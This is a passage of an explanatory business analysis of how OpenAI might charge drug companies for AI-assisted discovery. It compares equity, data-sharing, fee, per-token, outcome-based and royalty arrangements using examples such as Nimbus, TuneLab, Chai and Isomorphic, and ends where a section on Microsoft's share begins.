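Nimbus put the drug programme in a subsidiary, which let it sell the drug without selling the whole company. Takeda agreed to buy the subsidiary in December 2022 for $4 billion upfront. It promised another $1 billion if yearly sales reach $4 billion, and a further $1 billion if they reach $5 billion. Nimbus passed much of the upfront money to its shareholders, and Schrödinger received about $147 million in 2023, nearly as much as the roughly $159 million its software business brought in that year.

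Schrödinger received this money about four years before the FDA's expected decision on zasocitinib and will keep it even if the agency rejects the drug. A royalty would have paid nothing so far. Takeda was willing to pay early because zasocitinib had already done well in a Phase 2b trial.

Schrödinger's equity paid off early, but a royalty might eventually pay much more. If zasocitinib's sales reach $4 billion a year, a 3% royalty would pay $120 million every year. Schrödinger would receive about $37 million, once, from the first $1 billion sales payment if Nimbus divided it the same way as the upfront money.

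Nimbus is also a single, unusually good result. Schrödinger has had interests in many other projects that never produced a comparable payment, and the money from Takeda came fourteen years after Nimbus was founded. OpenAI could copy Schrödinger's approach by founding companies or taking shares in them, as it has done with Chai. It would then have to choose projects and help run them, which it doesn't have to do when it sells access to GPT-Rosalind.

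### TuneLab

Lilly uses a different kind of payment in TuneLab, which it launched in September 2025. The programme gives selected biotechnology companies free use of AI models that Lilly trained on its own research data. The models predict, for example, whether the body will absorb a compound or break it down too quickly. Lilly estimated that producing the data cost it more than $1 billion.

In exchange for using the models, the biotechnology companies contribute results from their own experiments, which improve the models for everyone, including Lilly. The first participants included Circle Pharma, which develops cancer drugs, and Daphne Koller's insitro.

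TuneLab uses federated learning, so Lilly doesn't need to see the data participants contribute. The system sends each participant a copy of the model. The participant's computers train that copy on private results and send back only the changes to the model's internal numbers. TuneLab combines the changes from all participants into a better shared model, then repeats the process. This lowers the risk of exposing a secret compound but can't eliminate it, because researchers have shown that the changes sometimes reveal information about the training data.

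Both parties benefit from this trade even if no drug is approved. A small company with a few hundred compounds can use what Lilly learned from a far larger number, including many that failed. Failed compounds are especially useful for training because journals seldom report them. Lilly gets better models within months or years, whereas a royalty from the same company would probably never pay anything.

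TuneLab is also the clearest case of a supplier providing AI in return for something other than a fee, which is how Albergotti described OpenAI's idea. If a small company can get useful models from Lilly in exchange for data, OpenAI would have to offer something considerably better to justify a share of sales. It may be able to do so for many tasks, since Lilly's models predict particular properties and can't read papers or plan a research programme.

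The arrangement can make financial sense for Lilly because it sells drugs, and a slightly better prediction of toxicity could save it from an expensive failure on one of its own projects. OpenAI has no drug programmes, so data would help it mainly by making its models more attractive to other drug companies. Drug companies might reasonably object to OpenAI using their results that way.

### Chai Discovery

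Chai is a closer parallel to OpenAI than Lilly is, because it sells access to its models and has no drugs of its own. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, co-founder Joshua Meier named Lilly, Novartis, argenx and Pfizer as partners. Another co-founder, Matthew McPartlon, described the product as "some piece of software", though Chai also employs antibody scientists.

The prices don't appear to be public, but Meier said that the partnerships were "paying off today" and that this income allowed Chai to keep investing in its models. This suggests that Chai receives a substantial part of the payment as fees during the contract, since new antibodies couldn't have earned royalties yet. The deals may also include milestones or royalties. Under its agreement with Lilly, announced in January 2026, Chai will also train a model on Lilly's data for Lilly's exclusive use, which could justify a higher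 price than ordinary software.

Meier and McPartlon had both worked at companies that developed their own drugs, but they chose not to do so at Chai. Meier argued that money spent on trials would be better spent on models. He also argued that selling to many companies helps expose the models' weaknesses. A company with a handful of its own drugs can have its chemists fix a disappointing design, and may not notice that its model works badly on other targets. Chai's customers test its claims on their own problems before they adopt the software.

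This is a good argument for charging fees. If a model works on hundreds of projects, customers can see its value within weeks, and Chai doesn't have to wait for a project to become a medicine. It is also awkward for OpenAI. Chai's design models are more specialised than a general language model, so Chai would seem to have a stronger claim to a royalty. If Chai can finance itself with fees, drug companies may ask why OpenAI needs a share of sales.

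Altman's answer would presumably be scale, because the research budget that pays for Chai's software may not stretch to a billion dollars of inference.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest competitors, has moved towards drug discovery in other ways. It bought the AI biotechnology start-up Coefficient Bio in April 2026 for roughly $400 million, as Mills notes, citing The Information. In June it launched Claude Science, which connects its models to scientific databases and analysis tools. In September it announced its own biological research laboratory. It also said its Claude model had helped discover a previously unknown enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, although some scientists thought the claim was overblown.

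If Anthropic's own laboratory discovers something valuable, Anthropic may be able to patent and license it without needing to claim a percentage of a customer's drug. But it would have to pay for the experiments and would own nothing if they failed. The $400 million for Coefficient Bio is also a fixed cost, more than three times the upfront payment in Insilico's deal with Lilly.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expressed a view on pricing similar to Friar's in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a short piece of advice from a model on how to change a molecule could be worth tens of millions of dollars to a drug company, and he expected some form of pay-for-results pricing to develop. He didn't propose a drug royalty or describe any contract, and there is no public sign that Anthropic has asked a customer for a royalty.

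Alphabet already has contracts of the kind Friar imagined, through Isomorphic. Google sells its general Gemini models by subscription and usage, as OpenAI does with its own. Isomorphic has the drug-design models and staff, and it signs the royalty contracts. Google DeepMind has released AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, for academic use but restricts its commercial use. A drug company that wants Alphabet's best technology for designing molecules therefore has a reason to deal with Isomorphic.

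Keeping Isomorphic separate from Gemini makes it easier to tell which drugs a royalty covers. Isomorphic earns royalties on drugs from agreed programmes. Alphabet gets no claim on a medicine when a Novartis employee asks Gemini to summarise a paper about it. OpenAI could set up a similar subsidiary, but it would need to hire drug designers and probably spend years building specialised models.

### What OpenAI would have to bring

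Most companies that receive royalties for AI discovery provide something their partners couldn't easily get elsewhere. Exscientia agreed to deliver molecules ready for development, and Lilly licensed drug candidates that Insilico had already found. Roche paid Recursion for maps that required a trillion laboratory-grown cells. Even Isomorphic, which relies most heavily on models and computing, works on named projects with models that competitors can't simply rent.

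A drug company can buy access to a general model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google at a published price. The drug company's own scientists choose the questions, and they make and test whatever the model suggests. Even a quick project involves a lot of chemistry. Recursion says it took 242 compounds and ten months to get from its first promising molecule to REC-7735, a cancer drug candidate.

Recursion also shows where a general model might fit into this business. Its Target Discovery Agent combines "frontier AI reasoning" with Recursion's own maps, and the company says scientists can extract insights in hours instead of weeks. If the reasoning helps find a target, Recursion stands to receive milestones and royalties from its partner. Under ordinary pricing, the supplier of the reasoning model, which Recursion doesn't name, would receive a usage fee.

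Unusual data don't always earn a royalty either. Recursion uses cancer patients' records from the company Tempus, and recorded $22.7 million in expenses for them in the second quarter of 2025. It treats the records as a purchase, like laboratory equipment. OpenAI would probably need to take responsibility for a particular drug project, or invest heavily in one, to get better terms than a data supplier.

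Under Sanofi's contract with Exscientia, Exscientia's ordinary royalty would rise no higher than the mid-teens, but it could reach 21% on a drug if Exscientia chose to help pay for the trials. This is the closest these contracts come to Altman's idea of acting as an investor. Sanofi would have to pay for those trials anyway, so every dollar from Exscientia saves it a dollar. But a billion dollars of inference would save a drug company a billion dollars only if it had been planning to buy the inference itself.

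## Why a drug company might accept or refuse

Albergotti compared OpenAI's proposal to giving Stephen King free Microsoft Word for a share of what his next book earns. King would refuse because Word is cheap, other programs work as well, and his choice of program would barely change the novel. For the everyday work of a drug company's scientists, OpenAI's models are also cheap and fairly easy to replace. They can contribute far more to a drug than Word does to a novel, but a supplier doesn't get a royalty just because it contributes a lot.

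### What the tokens cost

Suppose ten scientists spend three years looking for a drug candidate, working 250 days a year. Each scientist gives a model two million tokens to read per day, roughly the length of 200 research papers, and gets 200,000 tokens back. In total, the team would use 15 billion input tokens and 1.5 billion output tokens.

The table shows the bill at standard prices in late 2026. The prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the rate card OpenAI publishes for enterprise customers, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and ModelIndex.ai's *Gemini 4 Neon API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

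| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the three-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Rosalind | $10 | $50 | $225,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $180,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $180,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 | $67,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $45,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $2,250 |

Even GPT-6 Rosalind, the specialised life sciences model, would cost the team $75,000 a year, less than the salary of one experienced chemist.

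A 3% royalty would cost more. The royalty valued earlier was worth $4 million when the drug entered trials. At the start of a three-year search with a one-in-three chance of producing such a drug, it is worth about $1 million, more than four times the Rosalind bill. Cash is therefore the cheaper choice unless the team expects to use at least four and a half times as many tokens. If the drug could sell $3 billion a year, the team would have to use 19 times as many for the royalty to be cheaper.

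Teams that leave AI agents running for days could reach those levels. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 directing more than a thousand subagents on one job. But a team could cut its bill by giving much of the routine reading to a cheaper model or running it overnight. OpenAI takes 40% off GPT-6.2 Astra's token prices for eligible background requests with an eight-hour deadline.

Prices for the smaller models have also fallen fast. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. It cut GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, to $2 and $12. The ten scientists' tokens would have cost $24,000 with Luna before the cut and $4,800 after it. By the autumn, a company that had promised a royalty in June to save that $24,000 could have bought the same number of tokens from Luna's successor for less than $2,400.

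On OpenAI's enterprise rate card, the specialised model GPT-6 Rosalind Research costs $15 and $75 per million tokens, three times as much as the GPT-5.5 version. OpenAI apparently expects drug companies to pay more for a better model, and a higher price brings in money immediately.

Friar discussed the July cuts in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), where she argued that customers care about getting a scientific question answered, not about tokens. She thought they should measure the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, errors and human oversight. This is sensible advice for a drug company, since the best model may pay for itself by preventing one badly designed animal study. But the company can follow the advice by buying that model at the listed price, without giving up a share of its sales.

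### Rivals and the model's contribution

OpenAI's closest competitors charge similar prices. GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same as Claude Fable 5.2, and each is 20% cheaper than its predecessor (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*).

It's harder to say whether the models are equally good at drug research. According to R&D World, OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on LifeSciBench, a test of scientific work that OpenAI built. Newer models have since replaced the three models it beat. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of AI agents doing research, against 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that its restricted Mythos 5.2 model scored 85.1% on designing proteins that bind to a target. Neither company's comparison includes the other's newest life sciences model, so these results don't establish which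 is better for a particular project. Models are replaced so quickly that a drug company could owe royalties for decades in return for a lead that may last only months.

A drug company can't always switch AI suppliers immediately. Anthropic's safeguards send many biology questions to a weaker model, and a life sciences team has to pass a review to have them adjusted. OpenAI also requires a review for GPT-Rosalind. A company that has connected one supplier's model to its databases and laboratory systems would also have to rebuild those connections. Armstrong argues in *OpenAI's real IP play* that OpenAI's real aim is this kind of dependence, because a customer will accept worse terms once leaving is expensive. This is a reasonable worry about future subscription prices, but it is less relevant to a royalty, which the two companies would normally negotiate before the project starts, when the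 customer can still go elsewhere.

The comparison with Word is weakest when it comes to what the tool contributes. King writes his own sentences, whereas a model might propose the protein to target or the molecule itself. Zasocitinib's results against Sotyktu show how valuable a better molecule can be.

A supplier's price depends mostly on what the customer could do without it. A laboratory may need a DNA sequencer to find a disease gene, but several companies make sequencers, so the one it buys from gets only the price of the machine. If Claude or Gemini would have led the team to an equally good molecule, OpenAI's model has added very little that the company couldn't have bought elsewhere, even if the model did most of the design work. OpenAI would have a much better case for a royalty if no other model could find the molecule, but that is difficult to prove in advance.

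### A biotech short of cash

King can afford Word, but some drug companies are more like an unknown novelist who needs money to live on while writing. A publisher may pay such a writer an advance, keep most of the income if the book sells and absorb the loss if it doesn't. Altman's remarks about acting as an investor describe an arrangement closer to this one.

A small biotech whose first drug is about to enter trials might have little cash but want $1.5 million of computing to work out which patients are most likely to respond. Its investors might expect a return of 20% a year, because most companies like it fail. At that rate, the 3% royalty from the earlier example would cost the biotech about $1.1 million in today's money. An investor content with 15% would value the same royalty at $2.1 million. If OpenAI were that investor, both companies would gain from exchanging the royalty for $1.5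 million of computing, even if they agreed about the drug's chances.

The deal helps a biotech that needs money, but the biotech could instead sell the royalty to an investor for cash. It could spend the cash on tokens from any company, or on animal studies, chemists and rent, which tokens can't pay for. To compete, OpenAI would have to offer more computing than the cash would buy. It might manage this when it has spare capacity, because serving one more customer would then cost it less than the list price.

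The royalty would also still be owed if a larger company bought the drug. Any buyer would deduct the expected payments from its offer, so the biotech's shareholders would bear part of the cost long before the drug went on sale.

### A billion dollars of computing

The comparison with Word fails at the scale Altman described. A billion dollars spent on GPT-6 Rosalind would buy about 4,400 times as many tokens as the ten scientists used in three years. Few suppliers could provide that much computing, and even a large drug company would hesitate to pay for it before having a molecule.

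A drug company is most likely to accept when it thinks OpenAI is too optimistic about the drug. In the earlier calculation, a 14% royalty could repay $1 billion if the drug had a 30% chance of approval and sales of $10 billion a year. Suppose the drug company agrees about the sales but puts the chance at 10%. It would then expect the royalty to cost it about $330 million in today's money, and would prefer to let OpenAI pay for the computing. A company that put the chance at 50% would expect the royalty to cost $1.7 billion, and would rather pay for the computing itself.

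Some such deals may still be good for OpenAI. A large drug company might share OpenAI's optimism but prefer not to risk $1 billion of its own money on an untried method. OpenAI also knows more than the drug company about what its unreleased models can do, though less about the disease, the competing drugs and why earlier attempts failed.

A drug company could also wait for AI to become cheaper. In March 2026 OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said that the cost of running a state-of-the-art model had fallen 100-fold in 18 months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Chairman Said AI Model Costs Fell 100-Fold in 18 Months* (2026). If that continued, a computation that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in 18 months. The list prices of the best models have fallen much more slowly, and a competitor might find the drug in the meantime. Still, 18 months is a short delay in a project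 that takes more than ten years, and the company would keep all the revenue from its sales.

### Agreeing on which drugs to include

A royalty contract has to define which drugs it covers, and requiring proof of what a model contributed would be a poor way to do that. A team might ask Claude to compare possible targets, use GPT-Rosalind to suggest molecules and test them with Chai's software. One of the team's chemists might then change a ring of atoms in the best molecule, making it safe enough to develop. Each supplier could show that the team used its model, but not what the team would have done without it.

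The evidence would also have to last a decade or more, because a dispute over royalties would probably begin after the drug was approved. By default, Anthropic keeps the data from customers' use of its Fable models for 30 days, for safety monitoring, so the drug company would have to keep its own records and let somebody inspect them. Royalty holders routinely send accountants to check a company's sales figures, but checking the origin of a molecule would take scientists, who would see the company's failed compounds and perhaps its plans for other drugs.

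The two sides could avoid much of this by naming a project at the start. Every drug from that project would then carry the royalty, whatever the model had contributed, much as in Isomorphic's contracts. But the drug company could use OpenAI's computing to find a promising target, then start a separate project on it with another model. OpenAI would therefore want the royalty to cover any drug the company developed against that target for several years. The company would dislike that because it might owe OpenAI royalties on a drug its own chemists had designed.

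Even after signing, the company could act against OpenAI's interests. If it had two equally good drug candidates and owed a royalty on only one, it would have a reason to develop the other. A promise to make reasonable efforts on the project would help a little, though such promises are hard to enforce. The company would also have little reason to save tokens that OpenAI was paying for, but a spending limit would deal with that problem.

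Confidentiality is a further obstacle. Drug companies try to keep their targets secret, and OpenAI sells to many of them. If OpenAI held a royalty on one company's asthma drug while a competitor asked GPT-Rosalind for help with the same target, OpenAI would earn more if the first company won. It would have no such stake if it charged both companies the same fee. OpenAI might never misuse the competitor's data or weaken the answers the competitor receives, but the competitor would have to trust it not to.

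### Several royalties on one drug

OpenAI's royalty would often come on top of others. A drug company might already owe 3% of a drug's sales to a university, 8% to the company that discovered it and 2% to the owner of an antibody technology. Another 3% for OpenAI would bring the total to 16%. These royalties are based on sales rather than profit. If the drug company makes 30 cents on each dollar of sales before royalties, it would keep 14 cents after paying them, and OpenAI's 3 cents would be a tenth of the profit before royalties. For a drug with a small market, that could be enough to make the company drop it.

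Drug companies usually protect themselves with an anti-stacking clause, which lets them subtract part of the royalties they owe others from each royalty, down to a minimum. A typical clause might let them subtract half of the other royalties but never cut a rate by more than half. In this example, half of the other royalties is 6.5%, which is more than OpenAI's 3%, so OpenAI's royalty would fall to the minimum of 1.5% because of deals it had no part in.

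These clauses can be worth a lot of money. Cambridge Antibody Technology, a British company, helped discover the arthritis drug Humira, which Abbott sold. Abbott argued that royalties it paid to others reduced Cambridge's share from just over 5% of sales to about 2%. The High Court in London ruled for Cambridge in December 2004, and Humira later became the world's best-selling drug.

### Adverse selection

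Companies with the best drug candidates would give up the most money under a royalty, so they are the most likely to pay cash instead. OpenAI could end up with royalties mainly on weaker candidates.

Suppose OpenAI offers $4 million of computing for a 3% royalty, which is a fair price for the average-looking drug in the earlier example. Two companies, each with a candidate entering trials, consider the offer.

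| | Stronger candidate | Weaker candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval | 20% | 4% |
| Yearly sales if approved | $2 billion | $300 million |
| Value of a 3% royalty | $28.4 million | $0.9 million |
| Better choice for the company | Pay $4 million in cash | Give OpenAI the royalty |

If both accepted, OpenAI would receive royalties worth an average of $14.6 million for $4 million of computing. But the company with the stronger candidate pays cash instead, so OpenAI gets only the royalty on the weaker one, worth $0.9 million, and loses more than $3 million. It could raise the rate to 14% to break even on the weaker candidate, but companies with middling candidates would then refuse, leaving OpenAI with even weaker candidates.

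The economist George Akerlof described this problem, called adverse selection, in 1970 using the market for secondhand cars, where sellers know more than buyers about which cars are bad. Drug companies know less about their drugs than car owners know about their cars. Many drugs that looked excellent to their developers fail in Phase 2 trials, so a company's choice to pay cash is only weak evidence that its drug will work. Some good candidates also belong to companies that can't raise cash. Adverse selection would therefore make OpenAI's royalties worth less on average, but not necessarily worthless.

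OpenAI could reduce the problem by studying each project before investing, as Royalty Pharma does. To do this, it would need people who can judge trial plans and patents as well as AI models. It could instead ask for a small royalty on everything a company develops over several years, so that the company couldn't offer only its doubtful projects. Companies with strong pipelines would probably refuse, and the royalty would also cover drugs developed without OpenAI's models.

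Taking part of the price in cash would also help, because a company that pays half the computing bill has some confidence in the project.

### Royalties on laboratory tools

Drug companies have been arguing about reach-through royalties since at least the 1990s, when owners of patented genes, mice and laboratory methods began to ask for a share of what scientists found with them. The lawyers Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg made the best-known criticism in *Can Patents Deter Innovation?* (*Science*, 1998). They warned of an "anticommons", in which so many people own pieces of a technology that nobody can use all of it.

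Heller and Eisenberg saw the attraction of reach-through terms. A scientist with little money could use a tool immediately and pay only if the research produced something valuable, while the tool's owner got a chance at a much larger payment. Altman makes almost the same argument. But Heller and Eisenberg objected that many owners would demand these terms at once, each claiming part of the same future product, and that the claims would overlap or conflict. One of their examples was DuPont, which sought rights in discoveries that scientists made with its patented OncoMouse, a mouse bred to develop cancer.

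The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, responded with guidelines in December 1999. It asked universities and other grant recipients to share the research tools they made with its money without claiming royalties on, or rights in, what other scientists discovered with them. DuPont also agreed to let NIH-funded scientists at nonprofit institutions use the mice without such claims. The guidelines applied only to institutions that took NIH money, so a private company could still ask a drug company for a royalty.

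The courts then made it harder to get a royalty on drug sales through patent law. Housey Pharmaceuticals owned patents on a way of using cells to find compounds that block or activate a protein. It accused the German drug company Bayer of using the method to find a drug, and sued under a law against selling or importing products made by a patented process. In *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), a federal appeals court ruled that the law covers manufactured goods, not information. Housey's method could show that a compound worked, but Bayer made the drug by ordinary chemistry, so the patents gave Housey no control over its sales.

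A year later the same court ruled against the University of Rochester, which had tried another route. The university had discovered how to find compounds that block COX-2, an enzyme involved in pain, and had patented the use of such compounds as treatments. It sued the makers of the painkiller Celebrex, but the court held the patent invalid because the university had not described any compound that would block the enzyme.

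Neither case banned reach-through royalties. A lower court had rejected Bayer's separate claim that Housey was misusing its patents by seeking royalties on drugs, because Housey hadn't made them a condition of getting a licence. A drug company may still agree to such a royalty, but the tool's owner has to persuade it.

John Walsh, Ashish Arora and Wesley Cohen interviewed 70 lawyers, managers and scientists for a study published in 2003, and found that patents on research tools had rarely stopped worthwhile projects. Companies bought licences, found other methods, challenged weak patents or used the tools without permission. This is fairly good evidence that stacked royalties are a manageable cost, though the interviewers could easily have missed people whose projects never started.

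Suppliers of standard tools generally charge a price rather than royalties, as Schrödinger does for its software, so OpenAI would be asking drug companies to make an exception.

### Who owns a molecule designed with AI

OpenAI's ordinary contracts give it no share of a customer's drug. ConductAtlas' *Customer Output Ownership and IP Assignment* reproduces the relevant clause from the business terms OpenAI updated in May 2026. As far as the law allows, the customer keeps its rights in its inputs and owns the output, and OpenAI transfers any rights it has in the output to the customer. OpenAI would therefore have no claim to a molecule that GPT-Rosalind suggests under these terms, which is consistent with Weil's statement that any royalty would need a bespoke agreement.

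The same terms include a warning that outputs may not be unique, so another customer could receive something similar. Two companies asking about the same target might get the same molecule, and the patent would generally go to whichever applied first. A drug company negotiating a royalty could ask OpenAI not to run the same search for anyone else. That exclusivity might be worth paying for, and the company can't get it by buying tokens at the list price.

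OpenAI is also unlikely to use its own patents to demand a royalty. It pledged in *Our approach to patents* (2025) to use them only defensively, unless someone threatens it with legal claims or harms it or its users. Even without the pledge, *Bayer v. Housey* would make it difficult to use a patent on an AI method to claim rights over a drug found with that method.

The drug company, however, needs a patent of its own to keep cheaper copies off the market, and US law requires a human inventor. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), after the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to name his AI system as an inventor. The US Patent and Trademark Office then had to decide how much a person must contribute to an invention made with AI.

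In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance that required each human inventor to have made a "significant contribution", using a test that courts had developed for joint inventors. The office withdrew that guidance in November 2025 and issued *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*. It now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database, and no longer applies the joint-inventor test to one person working with AI. It asks whether a person conceived the invention, meaning formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing.

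Conception is easy to show when a chemist uses a model to check an idea. It is more doubtful when the chemist asks for a molecule that blocks a protein and patents the first answer unchanged, because the chemist arguably had only a goal in mind, not the molecule. A chemist who chose among many suggestions, altered the structure and tested the result would have a stronger claim, although examiners and courts have decided few such cases. The guidance tells examiners how to apply the law and doesn't bind the courts.

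To collect a royalty that depends on the model's contribution, OpenAI would want to show that GPT-Rosalind came up with the molecule, but the drug company would want to show that its chemists did so that it could keep its patent. A generic drug maker could use OpenAI's evidence to attack the patent. If it won, the drug company's sales would collapse, and so would OpenAI's royalty. Both companies would be safer with a separate contract that required the royalty on any drug from a named project and left the question of who thought of the molecule to the patent application.

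## How the idea fits OpenAI's search for revenue

OpenAI's operating costs in the third quarter of 2026 were more than twice its revenue, and it has contracts to buy far more computing than its current income could pay for. On the podcast, Friar mentioned drug sales as one of several ways to cover the cost of that computing. But most of the computing bills are due this decade, while royalties on drugs discovered now would mostly arrive in the next one.

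### Revenue, computing and cash

In her January essay, Friar gave OpenAI's annualised revenue as $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Annualised revenue is the income from a short period, such as a month, scaled up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than what the company collected that year. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electricity it can draw, grew from 0.2 gigawatts to 0.6 and then to about 1.9.

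In each of those years OpenAI had roughly $10 billion of annualised revenue per gigawatt. Friar believed that more computing would have brought in customers faster. That is plausible when customers are waiting for capacity, but the figures can't prove it, because a popular product would increase both revenue and computing. The figures give a rough idea of the sales OpenAI might lose by using computing for a drug project. At that ratio, $1 billion of yearly revenue corresponds to a tenth of a gigawatt, about 5% of OpenAI's capacity in 2025. The real share would be smaller, since OpenAI also uses some capacity to train models.

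OpenAI's revenue grew quickly for most of 2026. It rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, and annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Growth then stalled, with annualised revenue still about $50 billion at the end of November, some 20% below OpenAI's internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter, though it counts some sales through cloud companies that OpenAI leaves out.

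OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion that quarter. The Chinese financial site JRJ's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) points out that this excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, which would bring the loss to $13.5 billion. But the adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third.

OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). In February it expected to use $25 billion in 2026. Yang's *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (2026) attributes most of the outflow to computing contracts and hardware development, and puts the contracts' total cost at about $750 billion through 2030. Spread evenly over five years, that would be $150 billion a year. OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and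 $105 billion in 2027.

The Korean journalist Park (2026) reports in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* that OpenAI had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, enough for about three years at the rate it expects to burn cash in 2027. But in a July presentation, OpenAI forecast that it would spend $278 billion more than it took in between 2026 and 2030, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, so it has to keep raising money. In early December it was still trying to complete a $20 billion funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after reducing both figures. Borrowing is expensive because the major agencies haven't given OpenAI a credit rating.

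Even a very successful royalty business would be small beside these sums. Royalty Pharma has been buying royalties for thirty years, and its $3.25 billion in receipts for 2025 equal about 9% of OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026, or 3% of its forecast for 2027. A drug would need sales of $35 billion a year for a 3% royalty on it to supply 1% of the 2027 forecast.

### From subscriptions to royalties

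OpenAI's ways of charging differ in how closely the payment depends on what the customer gains. The table lists them from the loosest link to the closest.

| Way of charging | Who bears the cost if the AI doesn't help | When cash arrives | What the parties measure | What it earns now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | The customer | In advance, usually monthly | Users and months | No separate figure; probably most of OpenAI's consumer revenue |
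| Payment per token | The customer | As the customer uses the model, or soon after | Tokens | No separate figure; part of business revenue |
| Advertising | The advertiser, or OpenAI if it charges only for clicks | Within weeks | Views or clicks | About $3 billion a year |
| Commission on purchases | OpenAI | Soon after a purchase | Completed sales | No figure |
| Outcome-based pricing | OpenAI | Soon after each result | Completed tasks | No figure; open to some large customers |
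| Royalty or equity | OpenAI | A decade or more for most royalties; equity may pay sooner | A drug's sales, or the price of the shares | No known royalties; OpenAI holds shares in Chai |

Subscriptions are the steadiest of these. About 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay for one, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026). A chemist who opens ChatGPT twice a month pays the same as one who uses it to design a drug, so OpenAI's subscription income is the same whether the drug succeeds or fails.

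Payment per token follows the customer's activity more closely. Spending by OpenAI's API customers grows in proportion to the tokens they use, so Friar wasn't quite right when she wrote that it grows "in direct proportion to outcomes delivered". A team pays for every design it tries, even if none of them works. These charges are part of OpenAI's business revenue, which Greg Brockman, its president, says is now more than half of the total.

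With advertising, the advertiser pays, and the user's gain affects the price only indirectly. Park reports that ChatGPT's advertisements were bringing in about $3 billion a year by late 2026, or 6% of OpenAI's annualised revenue. That $3 billion is already nearly as much as Royalty Pharma collects from its whole portfolio.

A commission on purchases is the existing method most like a royalty, since both give OpenAI a percentage of a sale. If ChatGPT helps someone choose a $100 pair of shoes and OpenAI's commission is 2%, the shop pays $2. The customer might have bought the same shoes without ChatGPT, but $2 is too little to justify a legal dispute. A drug company that owed 3% of $1 billion in annual sales would pay $30 million a year, so it would have good reason to argue that its chemists could have found the molecule without OpenAI.

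### Payment for results

Outcome-based pricing is the only new arrangement on Friar's January list that is known to have reached customers. By late August 2026, some large customers could choose to pay only when OpenAI's AI completed a task, such as handling a customer support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. That report relied on one person with direct knowledge of the arrangement, according to *OpenAI新付费方式* (2026) from the Chinese technology site Synced.

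Friar offered some confirmation in September, when she said OpenAI was experimenting with prices based on business results rather than usage alone because customers wanted a return on their spending, according to Cnfol's *和众汇富研究手记：OpenAI试水效果定价* (2026), an investment firm's research note. This account is second-hand, but it agrees with The Information's report and with her July argument that customers should look at the cost of a successful outcome.

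OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, predicted in July that companies would pay more attention to outcome-based pricing within 12 months, as Chang (2026) reports in *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*. Taylor has a stake in that shift because he also co-founded Sierra, which sells customer-service agents and charges for results. Still, *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a survey in which 23% of companies building AI products used this kind of pricing, up from 18% six months earlier.

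Charging by result suits customer support well. Suppose a shop receives 100,000 support requests in a month, and an AI agent resolves 60,000 of them without help from staff. At 99 cents each, the price the software company Intercom set for its Fin agent, the shop would owe $59,400. The shop and the AI supplier could check the number against the chat records, which would also show when a person had taken over, so they would seldom disagree about who solved the problem. A customer who gave up and closed the chat might be counted as satisfied, but each such mistake would cost less than a dollar.

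The supplier also finds out quickly if its price is wrong. Intercom expected each resolution to cost it $1.21 at first, 22 cents more than it charged, so it would have lost $13,200 on 60,000 resolutions. It could see this within weeks and work to cut its costs. Its chief executive says Fin's profit margins later reached the level usual for software.

OpenAI might have to wait ten years to learn whether it had asked for a large enough royalty, and could sign a hundred more contracts on the same terms in the meantime. It would also have far fewer results to learn from. Luck would change the shop's monthly total by only a few hundred requests, but with royalties on 100 drug candidates, OpenAI could see anywhere from three to 13 approvals by luck alone. A drug's approval also depends on the work of many people over those years, including the chemists who improve the molecule and the doctors who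 run the trials.

OpenAI could charge for results in drug discovery without waiting for a drug to be approved. A contract might set a fixed fee for each target for which the model designs a protein that binds strongly enough in an independent laboratory's test. The results would be available within weeks, and Chai's experiment on 52 targets shows that they are easy to count. The drug company would take more of the risk than under a royalty, because it could pay for several good binders and still never get a medicine. But it would pay nothing for designs that failed the test, and OpenAI would be paid in the same year.

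### Microsoft's share

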